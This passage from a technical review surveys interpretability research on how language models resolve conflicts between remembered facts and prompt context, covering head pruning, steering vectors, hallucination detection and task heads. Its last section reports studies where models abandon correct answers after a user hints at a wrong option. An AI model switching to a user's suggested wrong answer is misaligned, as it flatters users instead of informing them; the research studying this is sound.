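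### Pruning whole groups of heads

Intervening on more heads gives more control. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, used the same prompt format as Yu and colleagues. They first blocked the final position's attention to different parts of the prompt in GPT-2 XL. In the early and middle layers, the final position needed information from the question, first about the relation (capital of) and then about the country.

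In the middle and late layers, the model needed information from the false statement. When it was going to answer "Warsaw", blocking attention to "London" made "Warsaw" more likely, and blocking attention to "Poland" in the false statement made it less likely. Part of the remembered answer therefore comes from the position of "Poland" there. Both answers depend on attention to the prompt, but they differ in which word the model attends to and what information it has already added at that word's position.

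When the prompt also contained a true statement, GPT-2 XL chose the true answer 97.6% of the time. It then mostly copied "Warsaw" from that statement and no longer extracted it from the position of "Poland", so a correct answer that agrees with memory can still be copied from the prompt.

To score heads, Jin and colleagues used path patching. For the context score, they patched one head at a time, with outputs from a run that had a placeholder in place of "London":

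context score = [*P*(London) − *P*(Warsaw)] in the normal run − [*P*(London) − *P*(Warsaw)] with the inserted output

They averaged this over many prompts to get the context score. A high score means the head makes "London" more likely when it can read the word. The memory score swaps the two answers and replaces "Poland" with the placeholder. To make a model rely on memory, they set the outputs of the heads with the lowest memory scores to zero. They used the context score in the same way to make it rely on context. Pruning about 5% of heads usually worked well.

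Across eight models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, pruning the heads that promote context answers raised the average share of memory answers from 49.7% to 93.7%. Pruning the heads that promote memory answers raised the average share of context answers from 50.3% to 88.8%. With enough heads removed, promoting memory was no harder than promoting context, unlike in Yu and colleagues' experiment with one head.

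Pruning the heads chosen using only prompts about capitals also affected other relations. In Llama-2-7B, it raised the share of memory answers from 19% to 74% for official languages and from 53% to 77% for the country a city is in. These relations are all geographical, so the test doesn't rule out heads like 15.7 that specialise in places.

The method also helped somewhat with realistic questions. Three models received five retrieved passages, at least one of which was relevant. Pruning 3% of heads raised the models' recall of the correct answer by 4.8 points on average, and adding an instruction to use the passages brought the gain to 6.2 points. Jin and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not measure how pruning affected the models' other abilities.

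### Heads that switch sides

The division into memory heads and context heads assumes that a head keeps its role when the prompt changes. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) tested this by changing how the prompt presents the false answer while keeping the question and the two possible answers the same. One version gives the false answer in a single sentence, as in the Poland example, and another gives it in a coherent paragraph with persuasive supporting details.

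In Gemma, they listed the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the false answer after a single sentence. Two of the four had the opposite effect after the paragraph. Removing head 9.3 raised the false answer's probability by 0.13 in the first case and lowered it by 0.17 in the second. For head 13.5, the change went from +0.11 to −0.13. (The paper calls these context heads, although a head whose removal helps the context would be a memory head in Jin and colleagues' terms. The reversal matters under either name.)

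Some of this could be a side effect of measuring probabilities. If a persuasive paragraph has already made the model almost certain of "London", removing a head can raise that probability only slightly, while any damage to the model can lower it. Removing almost any whole block made the remembered answer less likely on plain questions and more likely after the persuasive paragraph, which fits this explanation. But removing the other two heads on the list still raised the false answer's probability after the paragraph, by 0.04 and 0.08, so there was some room left for an increase. Repeating the test with logits would help settle how much of the reversal is real.

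Li and colleagues also found that the gains from removing individual components do not simply sum. After a persuasive paragraph, the remembered answer had a probability of 0.03. Removing the best single component raised it to 0.12 and removing the best three raised it to 0.24, but removing the best ten gave only 0.14, even though each of the ten had helped when removed alone. Removing an early head changes the input to later heads, so the later heads' scores from the intact model may no longer apply.

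They show how this can happen in a model with two layers and one head in each. In terms of the Poland example, the first head marks "London" as the word that followed an earlier use of the question's wording. The second head attends to "London" because of this mark and copies it. The second head also attends to "Poland" and writes "Warsaw" from there. The model answers "London" if

e^*C₁* × *C₃* > e^*C₂* × *C₄*

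where *C₁* and *C₂* determine how much the second head attends to "London" and "Poland", and *C₃* and *C₄* determine how strongly it writes the answer it gets from each.

Suppose *C₁* = 2, *C₃* = 1, *C₂* = 1 and *C₄* = 2. The left side is 7.4 and the right side is 5.4, so the model answers "London", and both heads appear to be context heads. Removing the first head erases the mark on "London", which reduces the left side to 1. The second head now produces "Warsaw", so an experimenter who also removes it because it was labeled a context head loses the answer they wanted. Li and colleagues prove that ordinary training can produce such a dual-purpose head in a simplified version of this model.

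The proposed remedy, JuICE, runs the model twice. The first run saves the outputs of a few selected heads, and the second adds or subtracts scaled copies of them. Changes to earlier heads therefore don't affect the copies used for later ones. JuICE selects only heads whose effect has the same sign in every type of prompt. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from memory in Gemma, averaged over six kinds of fact.

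| Method | No false statement | One false sentence | Persuasive paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 78.1 | 11.3 | 0.2 |
| Jin and colleagues' pruning | 61.2 | 41.1 | 42.4 |
| JuICE with one run | 76.7 | 59.4 | 52.7 |
| JuICE with two runs | 79.1 | 75.3 | 73.4 |

Pruning also lowered Gemma's score on plain questions by 17 points, a side effect that Jin and colleagues had warned about. Llama-2-7B's score fell by only about 2 points.

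These results weaken the idea that each important head is permanently a memory head or a context head, but some heads do have a consistent effect across prompts and subjects. The heads JuICE selected using only four examples about capitals also worked for book authors, athletes' sports and company founders. For many other heads, the labels describe what the head does on one kind of prompt. The distinction may apply more accurately to routes through the network, since Jin and colleagues' blocking experiment shows that information from "London" and from "Poland" has opposite effects, and a single head can be part of both routes.

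### Which answer wins in newer models

*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) repeated Yu and colleagues' experiment on 31 models, including Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters. Larger models still relied more on memory overall, although the trend varied by family. Seventeen of the 31 models were more likely to remember the capitals of countries that are mentioned often in text, but this effect disappeared in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. Those two models may have seen even rare countries often enough to remember them well. Another possible reason is that the frequency estimates came from general text, because Qwen3's training data are not public.

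A low rate of memory answers can mean that the model did not have the facts in memory, rather than that the context overrode them. Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters could not name the books' authors even when the prompt contained no false statement. Questions about capitals are a better test, because models with at least 1.4 billion parameters could name at least 85% of them.

The text between the false statement and the question can also affect whether a model answers from the context or from memory. When Fouilhé and colleagues inserted about 128 tokens of unrelated text on plant cells, Pythia-2.8B's rate of context answers rose from 29% to 93%. In some Qwen3 and Ministral-3 models, the same text reduced context answers by up to 28 and 39 points. A coherent paragraph supporting the false answer made that answer more likely in all 31 models. Comparisons between short and long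 prompts are therefore harder to interpret, because length alone changes the result in some models.

Post-training had no consistent effect either. For capitals, it raised the rate of answers from memory by 41 percentage points in the instruction-tuned Ministral-3 models and lowered it by 10 in Qwen3.

In every family, the logit lens clearly separated the two answers only in the second half of the network. This agrees with Ortu and colleagues' result, but both findings depend on reading the logits directly, which favours late layers.

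### Inducing copying and restoring recall

Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, changed the residual stream directly. They built pairs of sentences that contained the same wrong answer. In terms of the running example, one sentence might mention London's gardens, and the other might claim that London is the capital of Poland. They averaged the model's internal vectors over thousands of examples of each kind and subtracted one average from the other:

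*v* = average vector for irrelevant sentences − average vector for relevant sentences

Adding a multiple of *v* while the model processes "London" should make it treat the statement as irrelevant and answer from memory. Subtracting a multiple should make it treat an irrelevant mention of London as the answer.

Restoring recall required a multiplier of 30, while inducing copying required only 3. Restoring recall also worked only at the position of the false answer and made the output less fluent, whereas the researchers could induce copying from several positions. They conclude that copying is easy to reactivate and recall is harder to restore.

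"Easier" here refers to how small and flexible the intervention can be, not to how often it succeeded. On PopQA, a set of questions about well-known and obscure entities, the best intervention on Gemma2-2B restored the remembered answer in 66% of cases and induced copying in 34%. On OLMo-2-1B, the figures were 25% and 15%.

The prompt may account for some of the asymmetry. Farahani and colleagues instructed the models to copy an exact answer from the context if one was present, and to use their own knowledge only if it was absent or unclear. Restoring recall therefore meant overcoming this instruction as well as the false statement. Testing with a neutral instruction would show how much of the tenfold difference comes from the model. Yu and colleagues found a similar asymmetry with no such instruction, but Jin and colleagues did not find one when they pruned many heads, so the asymmetry is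 probably not a fixed property of how models handle conflicts.

Their best layer for restoring recall in Gemma2-2B was layer 6 of 26, a relative depth of 0.23. An intervention can evidently affect the answer many layers before the late heads write it, although the effect may still pass through those heads.

### Feed-forward blocks and errors in document-based answers

In the Poland prompt, the context contradicts a correct memory. But people usually give a model a document because they want the model to use it. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) studied cases where the document is accurate but the answer contradicts it or adds something it doesn't support. The paper analyzed Llama-2-7B-chat on RAGTruth, a dataset in which people had marked such errors.

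They developed two scores. The external context score measures how closely each generated token matches the parts of the document that a head attends to. For each head, they take the 10% of document tokens that receive the most attention and average their final-layer vectors to get *e*. They compare this with the final-layer vector *xₙ* of the current token:

external context score = (*e* · *xₙ*) / (‖*e*‖ ‖*xₙ*‖)

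This is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. The parametric knowledge score measures how much a feed-forward block changes the model's prediction. They apply the logit lens just before and just after the block and compare the two probability distributions:

parametric knowledge score = JSD(distribution before the block, distribution after the block)

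JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they differ.

Of the model's 1,024 heads, 1,006 had lower external context scores when the answer contained an error. The heads whose scores were most closely associated with errors tended to be copying heads, although the correlations were moderate (0.41 and 0.46). Feed-forward blocks in the later layers had higher parametric knowledge scores when the answer contained an error. Further analysis suggested that the heads usually attended to the right part of the document and the model more often lost the information afterwards.

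Both scores are indirect. A difference that appears in 98% of heads probably reflects how closely the whole answer follows the document, more than what any individual head does. The parametric knowledge score also does not measure the direction of a change. A block that moved probability from "London" to "Warsaw" would get the same score as a block that reversed that change. The score therefore identifies late blocks with a large effect, but it cannot show that what they add comes from memory.

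Sun and colleagues tested the causal claim on answers without errors. They added noise to the attention of copying heads and, separately, amplified the late feed-forward blocks. Both changes made the correct answers less likely, more so than the same changes to other heads and blocks. This shows that faithful answers depend on these components, but not that the components cause naturally occurring errors.

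To detect errors, ReDeEP sums the parametric knowledge scores of selected late blocks and the external context scores of selected copying heads, weights each sum, and subtracts the second from the first. The table shows the AUC for a version that compares passages instead of single tokens. AUC is the probability that an answer with an error gets a higher score than one without, and guessing would give 0.5. Dolly is a second dataset with accurate documents.

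| Model | RAGTruth, ReDeEP | RAGTruth, best other method | Dolly, ReDeEP | Dolly, best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.746 | 0.729 | 0.795 | 0.711 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.824 | 0.809 | 0.842 | 0.721 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.729 | 0.709 | 0.735 | 0.704 |

The F1 scores, which combine the share of errors found with the share of alarms that were correct, ranged from 0.69 to 0.76 on RAGTruth and from 0.71 to 0.78 on Dolly. The improvement over other detectors was small on RAGTruth and mostly larger on Dolly. The passage version also uses a separate embedding model to compare text, so its results do not come entirely from Llama's internal activity. The version that compares single tokens did better on RAGTruth with Llama-3-8B (0.752) but worse on Dolly (0.670).

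Sun and colleagues also used the scores to change answers during generation. When the error score for a token was high, they strengthened the copying heads and weakened the late feed-forward blocks. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, rated the resulting answers as more truthful overall than those of the unmodified models. Since the method changes both at once, this comparison does not show how much each contributed.

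### When the question shows a picture

Feed-forward blocks also matter much earlier in the network, at the words that name the subject of a question. Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, studied this in vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. They gave the models a false statement in text, for example about where a building is, and then asked about the building, either naming it or showing a picture of it. They used only cases where the model could recognise the subject and knew the true answer.

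Most models relied more on memory when questions used pictures instead of names. Gemma-3-12B gave a building's location from memory 2% of the time when the question included its name and 83% of the time when it included a picture. For the artist of an artwork, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rate of memory answers rose from 4% to 52%. The difference was usually small for birth years, and Gemma-3-27B showed little difference for most questions.

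To find the cause, Paraselli and colleagues removed groups of five feed-forward blocks at the positions of the name or picture. Removing early or middle blocks made the models much less likely to answer from memory when the question used a picture, but had less effect when it used a name. These blocks seemed to add more remembered facts about the subject for pictures than for names.

The researchers then prevented the name's positions from attending to the false statement, and the models shifted strongly toward memory. Most of that shift disappeared when the researchers kept the attention blocked but restored the feed-forward outputs from the normal run. Attention to the statement had therefore been reducing what the feed-forward blocks added. If the Poland prompt works the same way, "Poland" in the question attends back to the false statement, and the feed-forward blocks that follow add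 less information about Warsaw. The late heads would then have less to recall before any of them acts on "London".

The same tests had little effect with pictures. A model needs several layers to recognise what a picture shows, and by then most of the feed-forward blocks that add remembered facts have already run. Including more images in the supplied context reduced the difference between names and pictures, but asking the model to reason step by step hardly did.

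## How instructions and wording change what the same heads do

Li and colleagues found heads in Gemma that switched between promoting and opposing a false claim, depending on whether the prompt stated it in one sentence or in a persuasive paragraph. But the paragraph added supporting details as well as new wording, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. To measure the effect of framing alone, an experiment has to keep the facts in the prompt the same and change only the instruction, wording, example style or chat format.

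Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, studied knowledge conflicts using prompts that each contain a false text, a question, and an instruction either to consider only the context or to ignore it. If the text gives London as the capital of Poland, the right answer is "London" under the first instruction and "Warsaw" under the second.

Pair accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly under both instructions, so a model that always or never copies from the context scores zero. Fine-tuning on 2,048 examples brought Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 95% pair accuracy.

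A language model wrote the false texts, which cover 23 kinds of fact. These texts do not always test memory alone. One claims that Pasi Rautiainen is a citizen of Tunisia but also calls him Finnish-born, so a model that should ignore the text could still take the right country from it.

### One direction in the middle of the network

To find where the instruction takes effect, Minder and colleagues ran the fine-tuned model on the same text and question under both instructions. They then copied the outputs of whole attention layers from one run into the other, at the final position only. Copying layers 12 to 16 (of 32) was enough to switch the answer in either direction.

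To test whether layers 12 to 16 bring in the answer itself, Minder and colleagues decoded the residual stream at every layer, using the model to translate its own intermediate vectors into words. When they patched the model toward the context's answer, that answer stayed improbable until after layer 24. So layers 12 to 16 probably bring in the instruction, and later layers retrieve the answer it calls for.

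Layer 24, at a relative depth of 0.75, seems to matter both for answers recalled from memory and for answers taken from the context. In tests that swapped one answer for another under the same instruction, neither kind transferred properly without patching that layer. Patching only layers from 24 on was enough to transfer the context's answer, which fits the other evidence that copying happens late. Feed-forward blocks at the final position contributed less. Patching all of them gave the transferred memory answer a probability of at most 54%, compared with 86% from patching seven attention layers.

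Minder and colleagues then asked how much of the residual stream needs to change to switch the model between sources. They looked for a single direction, a vector *u* of length 1, in the stream after layer 16. The dot product *u* · *h* gives the position of any vector *h* along that direction. If *h* comes from a run with one instruction and *h′* from a run with the other, the patched vector is

*h* − (*u* · *h*) *u* + (*u* · *h′*) *u*

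The first subtraction removes *h*'s component along *u*, and the last term adds the component from the other run. If the two components are 5 and −4, the patch moves *h* by 9 units along *u* and changes nothing perpendicular to *u*. Training kept the model's weights frozen and adjusted *u* so that the patched model would give the answer that the other instruction called for.

Once they had *u*, they no longer needed a second run. They deleted the instruction from the prompt and set the value along *u* by hand:

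steered vector = *h* − (*u* · *h*) *u* + *c* *u*

Setting *c* to 6 made Llama answer from the context, and setting it to −6 made the model answer from memory. With these settings and no instruction, the fine-tuned model reached a pair accuracy of 83%, 12 points below its score with an instruction.

### Steering models that were not fine-tuned

To test whether fine-tuning had created the direction, Minder and colleagues applied the same *u* to the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had not been fine-tuned on the task. Its pair accuracy was 73% with no examples in the prompt, well above its accuracy with the written instruction. The ordinary model evidently can answer from either source, but the instruction does not reliably make it use the one requested.

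In the base model, the same intervention gave a pair accuracy of 0% without examples. Minder and colleagues attribute this to the model's lack of training in following instructions, though the chat format they used for its prompts may also have contributed. With ten worked examples in the prompt, steering worked better on the base model than on the fine-tuned one. The direction can therefore affect a model with no instruction tuning if something else in the prompt gets the model to answer in the right form. It had relatively little effect on a fine-tuned version of the base model, possibly because that model's weights had moved furthest from those of the model used to find *u*.

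Activity in unsteered models suggests that they normally use *u*. The intervention alone doesn't show this, because it can find a direction that changes the output but that the model rarely uses. The value along *u* differs between prompts with the instruction "only consider the context" and prompts with "ignore the context", and the gap is wider in versions of Llama that do the task better (a correlation of 0.91). Weak versions seem to fail partly because the instruction does not move them far enough along *u*. Minder and colleagues trained separate directions for Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Gemma-2-9B by the same method, and the correlation was above 0.87 in both.

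The settings for context and memory were also about the same size, at 6 and −6 in Llama and 5 and −5 in Mistral (with the signs reversed). They did not show the tenfold asymmetry that Farahani and colleagues found between restoring recall and inducing copying, although the two kinds of setting are not directly comparable.

Steering worked better when the model could copy the answer from the context than when it had to reason from the context. In an arithmetic version of the task, the prompt might state that (5 + 1) / 2 = 7, which gives the answer outright, or only that 5 + 1 = 8, which changes one step. Models were generally better at the first kind, with or without steering. The direction may therefore control copying more than it controls reasoning with the supplied information. Since the search covered whole attention layers, it did not identify which heads write to the direction and which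 respond to it.

### Reading another fact from the same prompt

An instruction can also determine which part of the supplied context a model uses. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, studied this with prompts that describe a small graph, meaning a set of points and one-way links between them. The points have invented names, so parametric memory cannot supply the answer:

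- Fact 1: the link from Perepoda to Botageto is present.
- Fact 2: the link from Botageto to Kubeluso is absent.
- Fact 3: the link from Perepoda to Kubeluso is absent.

The two questions are whether the link in Fact 1 is present and whether the link in Fact 2 is present, so the prompts differ by a single digit.

In a first experiment, Mohapatra and Bassett compared two other questions about the same graph. One was whether a path leads from the first point to the third through the second, and the other was whether a direct link connects the first and third. For each question, they pushed a head's output a fixed distance and measured how far later components moved in response.

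In Falcon-H1-1.5B, switching from the path question to the direct-link question more than doubled the first head's effect on the third, from 0.0107 to 0.0238 standard deviations per standard deviation of push. Its effect on the second head shrank from −0.0145 to almost zero. The pattern of effects changed in all five models tested, which have 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. But among the three selected heads in Gemma-2-9B, the effects kept nearly the same proportions. The angle between the patterns for the two questions was 0.5 degrees, compared with 31 degrees in Qwen3-14B.

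They also changed individual facts inside the model by adding the difference between "present" and "absent" to the vectors at a fact's position at layer 12. When the question depended on that fact, this moved the answer 13 to 17 logits more in Gemma and 36 to 52 more in Qwen than when it didn't. Information about a fact is therefore in the residual stream whatever the question, and the question affects how much that information influences the output.

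Resetting the vectors between the end of the question and the final position shows how far this information had travelled. In Gemma, resetting them at layer 23 of 42 removed about half of the extra effect, so much of the information reached the end of the prompt after that layer. In Qwen, resetting them at layer 32 of 40 removed almost all of the extra effect.

### Switching the fact with an early edit

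In the main experiment, Mohapatra and Bassett left the written question alone and changed the model's activity early in the network:

1. They collected residual-stream vectors from prompts that ask about Fact 1 and from prompts that ask about Fact 2. In all of these, the two facts were both present or both absent, so the right answer was the same.
2. They subtracted the average for Fact 1 from the average for Fact 2.
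3. They ran the model on new prompts that ask about Fact 1 and added this difference just before layer 12, from the position that specifies the fact to the end of the prompt.

The models then answered as if the question were about Fact 2. To see how individual heads changed, Mohapatra and Bassett measured each head's response to a fact:

response = average of ‖output with the fact present − output with the fact absent‖²

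The fact's share is this value divided by the sum of the responses to all three facts. The table shows results for two heads in each model, selected partly because removing answer-related activity from them hurt performance.

| Measure | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers switched, where the two facts differ | 512 of 512 | 512 of 512 |
| Answers kept, where the two facts agree | 512 of 512 | 512 of 512 |
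| Lead of the answer to the written question, in logits | +9.0 → −9.0 | +24.1 → −24.1 |
| Earlier head | 26.9 | 24.17 |
| Its response to Fact 1 | 81.6 → 8.4 | 23.4 → 2.9 |
| Its response to Fact 2 | 6.5 → 83.5 | 3.8 → 22.7 |
| Increase in Fact 2's share | 78.9 points | 68.7 points |
| Later head | 32.7 | 32.13 |
| Increase in Fact 2's share | 97.1 points | 91.8 points |

The first three rows combine edits in both directions (from Fact 1 to Fact 2 and back), and the other rows cover prompts that ask about Fact 1. Random edits of the same size did not change any of the 1,024 answers in either model. After the edit, head 26.9 in Gemma responded about as strongly to Fact 2 as it had to Fact 1 before. Its weights did not change, so the difference came from what earlier layers passed to it.

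This shift doesn't prove that the heads read the facts directly. When the model is asked about Fact 1, changing Fact 1 always changes the right answer and changing Fact 2 never does, so a head that only passed on an answer computed earlier would show the same shift.

Most late heads changed in the same way, which also suggests that the shift is not specific to heads that fetch information. Mohapatra and Bassett scored every head from −1 to 1. A positive score means the head's response moved from the requested fact to the other one. The median score in the last layers was 0.93 in Gemma and 0.85 in Qwen. By that depth, the stream at the final position probably contains little about the irrelevant facts for any head to respond to.

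Neither of the selected heads controls the switch on its own. Restoring one head's original output while leaving the early edit in place, Mohapatra and Bassett undid only 1.1% or 1.6% of the shift in Gemma, depending on the head, and 0.6% or 1.4% in Qwen. As with the name movers, other heads may carry the same information or compensate for the change.

The edit starts at the digit in the question, so it may work mainly by making later layers process the "1" as a "2". It is applied at layer 12, at a relative depth of about 0.3 in both models, which is early enough to redirect the later heads. But the experimenters chose that layer, so the experiment doesn't show where the model normally processes the question.

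The edit also changed how one head affects another. For each prompt, Mohapatra and Bassett used small pushes on the earlier head to build a linear map that predicts the later head's response. They built one map with the early edit and one without it. Using the map that matched the model's current state, edited or unedited, reduced the prediction error by 53.6% in Gemma, compared with using the average of the two maps. In Qwen the reduction was only 5.0%, and even the matched map did 19% better than predicting no response.

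Other facts in the prompt can have a similar effect. Mohapatra and Bassett asked versions of the two models fine-tuned on graph questions whether two links were both present. They gave the earlier head the same push each time, which stood for adding one of the links. The added link could change the answer only if the other link was present. When it was, the later head's squared response was 1.40 times as large in Gemma and 1.53 times as large in Qwen as when it was absent. After comparison with random pushes, the Gemma result held for only one of the two links.

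### Instructions and examples use mostly different heads

A prompt can specify a task without describing it. "Map a country to its capital city" and a list of countries with their capitals call for the same answer to "Egypt". Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, tested whether the two prompts work through the same heads. They used function vectors, which are vectors that make a model perform a task when an experimenter adds them to its residual stream. The standard way to build one from examples has three steps:

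1. Run the model on prompts with worked examples, and average each head's output at the final position.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples so that they no longer demonstrate the task. Insert one head's average output, and measure how much this raises the probability of the right answer.
3. Select the heads with the largest effects across many tasks, and add up their average outputs for the task in question.

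Davidson and colleagues adapted this method to instructions. Instead of shuffled examples, they used text of similar probability but unrelated to the task, such as passages from Wikipedia or instructions for a different task. They covered about 50 datasets and selected 20 heads for each kind of prompt. When the prompt contained only the item to process, such as "Egypt", adding the vector from instructions raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models.

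The two sets of 20 heads shared only 4 heads in the Llama-3.1-8B models and 7 in the Llama-3.2-3B models, though this is more than expected by chance. Two random sets of 20 from the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B would share 0.4 heads on average.

The two sets of heads are not interchangeable. Davidson and colleagues also built mixed vectors, using the heads found with one kind of prompt and the outputs recorded with the other. Combining heads found with instructions and outputs from examples generally worked better than the reverse. The researchers suggest that learning from examples is more basic to language models. Vectors from instructions were more effective in instruction-tuned models, although those vectors could steer some of the corresponding base models.

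Adding both vectors usually raised accuracy further, which might mean that they carry different information. But in some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the gain may come from adding a larger vector.

### Heads that name the task

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, found much more overlap by applying the logit lens to each head's output and checking whether the resulting words described the task. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, head 16.25 produces words like "cities" after "The capital city of Japan is". It also does so after "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:", where no word names the task. When the task is to name a product's maker, the same head produces words like "companies".

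Yang and colleagues call these lexical task heads. A head qualifies on one prompt if at least one of its top ten words is on a list of terms for the task. It qualifies for a style of prompt if this happens on at least 10% of the prompts in that style. On prompts that the model answered correctly, instructions and examples shared an average of 73% of these heads across 17 tasks.

They also tested whether the heads produce interchangeable signals from instructions and from examples. They averaged the heads' outputs over prompts of one type, multiplied the average by a constant, and inserted it into prompts that gave only the item, such as "Japan:". Outputs from instructions and from examples raised accuracy by similar amounts. Outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect. Identifying the task this way recovered 10% to 90% of normal performance,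 depending on the task.

The 73% overlap is compatible with the small overlap Davidson and colleagues found, because the two experiments select heads by different properties. Davidson and colleagues rank heads by how much each raises the probability of the right answer and keep the top 20 across all tasks. Yang and colleagues select heads separately for each task, by the words in their output, and keep every head that passes a fairly low threshold. A head whose output names the task may therefore fall outside the top 20, and an influential head can carry task information that the logit lens does not turn into recognisable words.

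Llama could therefore have a shared signal that identifies the task, along with other signals that depend on whether the task came from an instruction or from examples. Yang and colleagues accept this and describe the lexical heads as a partial mechanism. Neither figure measures how much of the model's total computation the two kinds of prompt share.

### Weak task signals and wrong answers

Small changes in wording can greatly affect performance on these tasks. In one comparison with Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy at naming antonyms of the same words varied fourfold between prompts. Yang and colleagues found that prompts the model answered correctly activated more lexical task heads than prompts it answered incorrectly, and the heads' outputs were larger on average. Adding worked examples had a similar effect. In 14 of the 17 tasks, accuracy rose with the number of active heads or the size of their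 output.

A correlation like this could arise if clear prompts made every part of the model work better. Yang and colleagues therefore took prompts that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had answered incorrectly and replaced the outputs of the lexical task heads with scaled-up averages from successful prompts. This corrected some of the answers. It also increased how many recall heads promoted the right answer and how strongly they did so. (Yang and colleagues call these retrieval heads, although they recall facts from memory.) A weak task signal therefore causes some of the failures, but many remained after the intervention.

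Ambiguous examples in a prompt can also activate the wrong task. One prompt contains the examples "Siri: Apple" and "Hwasong-6: North Korea", followed by a question about the Bluesmobile, the car from *The Blues Brothers*. The intended answer is its maker, Dodge, but North Korea could be either the maker of the Hwasong-6 missile or its country. The model answered "America". Heads for naming a country were more active, and heads for naming a maker less active, in prompts with the Hwasong-6 example than in prompts with a clear example such as "Gmail: Google".

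Most of these tasks ask for an answer that is in parametric memory but not in the prompt, such as a capital, a translation or an antonym, so the experiments bear only indirectly on copying from a document. They suggest that heads which carry the task can determine what later recall heads produce. Task heads that carry a question about a biography may affect copying in a similar way. Whether lexical task heads also become weaker when a model misreads a document is a separate question.

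### Task framing in larger models

Larger models respond strongly to an instruction about which source to use. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, measured this in five instruction-tuned models by giving them false statements about films, books and other subjects. The paper argues that earlier research reached conflicting results because it mixed three situations, or regimes:

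- The model sees only a document, and its answer depends mainly on how coherent and assertive the document is.
- The model's own answer is also explicitly in play, so how well the model knows the fact matters most.
- The task determines which source the model should use.

In the second regime, the model first answered the question from memory, and the next message presented the false statement as a new, conflicting source. In the third, the instruction was either to use only the document or to use the model's own knowledge. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer, in percent.

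| Model | Statement alone | After its own answer | "Only the document" | "Your own knowledge" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98 | 84 | 100 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99 | 85 | 100 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98 | 96 | 100 | 12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85 | 73 | 100 | 51 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96 | 53 | 100 | 71 |

The first two columns use about 450 questions and the last two use 100. The instruction changed the rate by 29 to 94 percentage points, while the false statement stayed the same. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash can therefore resist a statement they would otherwise accept almost every time. Gemini accepted the false statement even after giving its own answer, so it seems to defer to the prompt unless explicitly instructed otherwise.

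This comparison changes slightly more than the choice of source, because the instruction to use the model's own knowledge also warned that the document might contain errors. That warning alone could have reduced the models' reliance on the document. Without a document, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so many false statements did not contradict a correct answer the models could give from memory.

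The models also gave the false answer more often when the subject was obscure. Under the instruction to use its own knowledge, Llama 4 Maverick gave the false answer for 56% of obscure subjects and 27% of well-known ones, and DeepSeek V3 did so for 76% and 39%. When GPT-5.5 had first given its own answer, it switched to the false one for 95% of obscure subjects and 71% of well-known ones. Merely reminding GPT-5.5 of its earlier answer in the same message as the false statement had almost no effect, so the layout of the conversation matters as well as its content.

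These results measure only the models' answers, so they do not show what inside the models causes the change. An instruction could work by moving the residual stream along a direction like the one Minder and colleagues found in smaller models. Researchers could test this in Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3, whose weights are public.

### Assertive and coherent wording

The evidence on assertive wording is less direct. Jeripity Venkata cites Du and colleagues (2024), who found in controlled tests that models are more likely to follow the context when it is worded assertively. Hagström and colleagues (2025) found almost no correlation between how assertive real documents are and whether models use them. Jeripity Venkata used only assertive false statements, so the experiment cannot show whether models would have rejected statements worded more tentatively.

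The coherence of a passage may explain why studies disagree about how often models follow the prompt over what they remember. Longpre and colleagues (2021) replaced the correct name in a passage with a wrong one, and models kept their remembered answer about 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues (2024) used fluent passages written to support the wrong answer, and models followed them about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata argues that swapping a name leaves other details that still fit the original name, which makes the passage less believable.

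This is plausible and agrees with Fouilhé and colleagues' results for coherent paragraphs. But the 2021 and 2024 experiments also used different models and questions. A fluent supporting passage usually adds new claims and repeats the false answer, which gives copying heads more places to copy it from. Testing wording alone would require passages that make the same claims equally often and differ only in how confidently they express them.

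## Hints in the prompt and the effect of chat format

A user can change a model's answer without giving an instruction or evidence. For example, a model that correctly answers D to a multiple-choice question may switch to B when the user adds "I think the answer is B". *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) traces the attention heads behind this switch and examines which stages of training affect it.

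### Four kinds of hint and the heads behind them

Gupta and colleagues gave models questions from four public benchmarks, both with and without a hint toward a wrong option. They counted an answer as changed if the model was right without the hint and chose the hinted option with it. Instruction-tuned models changed between 4% and 98% of their correct answers, depending on the model and the hint.

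To find the heads, they patched one head at a time at the last position of the prompt, using its output from the same question without the hint. They use two labels:

- A reader head's strongest attention falls most often on the letter of the hinted option.
- A writer head restores many right answers when patched, but its strongest attention usually falls elsewhere.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the three readers are heads 16.19, 18.28 and 20.14, and the main writer is head 17.24. All four are at relative depths of 0.50 to 0.63.

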